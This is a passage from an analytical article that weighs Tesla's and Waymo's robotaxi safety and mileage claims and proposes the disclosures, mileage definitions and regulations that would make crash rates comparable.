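If every mile in the total was driverless, weekly mileage would also have had to grow by about 18% a week after 18 October, by which time Tesla had reported 3.1 million miles. By the end of November, each of the roughly 1,300 cars would have been driving about 1,150 miles a week, twice the October figure and not far below Waymo's average in February. Such growth is possible, but Tesla more likely included miles with an employee aboard.

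Even if every mile was driverless, the total would be sixth-ranked evidence, because Tesla announced it without any crash data.

### Waymo's 95%

Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes, three compared with the 58 expected of human drivers, is much better supported. Waymo counted the crashes itself, but it used federal reports that it must file and took the severity of injuries from police reports. The result could easily have been unfavourable, because Waymo would have had to report dozens of serious crashes if its cars had only matched human drivers. IIHS did not test the 95% figure, but it found 81% fewer injury crashes, which makes a large reduction more credible.

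However, the result doesn't apply equally to every city. About 32 of the 58 expected crashes come from the Bay Area, where human drivers have the highest rate of serious crashes per mile. In Austin, Waymo had none when human drivers would have had about 3.6. Human drivers would match that record about 3% of the time, so the evidence for Austin alone is good but far from conclusive. The figure also combines old and new software and provides little evidence about driving in snow.

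An outsider can therefore trust Waymo's claim for the city streets it served up to June 2026, while Musk's claim shows only that Tesla's Austin service had grown large. Tesla's best claim based on the same kind of evidence as Waymo's is its October report of no injuries in 3.1 million miles. That claim would rank fourth, or second if Tesla published its definition of an injury and the reports it had checked.

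### What companies would need to disclose

Five disclosures would make most of these comparisons possible:

- miles driven with nobody aboard, by month, city and type of road;
- every crash above a common threshold, with a full description;
- how often remote staff changed what a car did, and how far they drove it themselves;
- how often cars stopped in a traffic lane, and for how long;
- the dates of major software releases.

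*Not All Miles Are Created Equal*, a July 2026 newsletter from the analyst firm The Road to Autonomy, proposes that every company publish live counts of its supervised and unsupervised miles. Miles would count as unsupervised only if a car had no safety driver or front-seat observer, or a truck had nobody in the cab. This would have prevented the confusion over Tesla's 10 million miles. But the proposal also classes miles as supervised if any human is "capable of taking control of the vehicle". Tesla's remote employees can do that once a car has stopped, so under a literal reading all of Tesla's driverless miles would be supervised. A separate count of remotely driven miles would avoid this.

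Monthly totals would also be more useful than a live counter, because crash reports come out later than mileage. Motorhead counted 24 driverless Tesla incidents up to the end of September, or about 12 per million miles driven by then. Dividing the same 24 by the mileage to 18 October gives fewer than 8, because that mileage includes October but the incident count does not.

Companies can use the same definition in their reports when a state sets one. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* uses figures that Waymo and Cruise both reported. Three people sharing a five-mile ride count as 15 passenger-miles, and empty trips don't count. The definition is clear, but it measures how much people use the service, while calculating a crash rate requires the distance each car drove, including empty trips.

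Waymo follows the RAVE checklist, a common method for comparing automated cars with human drivers. The checklist sets out good practice for such studies and is being developed into an international standard, but researchers can't use it without mileage data. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

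Some officials have proposed compulsory disclosure. Senator Markey's bill would require companies to report miles and unplanned stops, and San Francisco's transport agency wanted California to break mileage down by area. If a federal law required only totals, as California's new rules do, outsiders still couldn't compare Waymo and Tesla in Austin.
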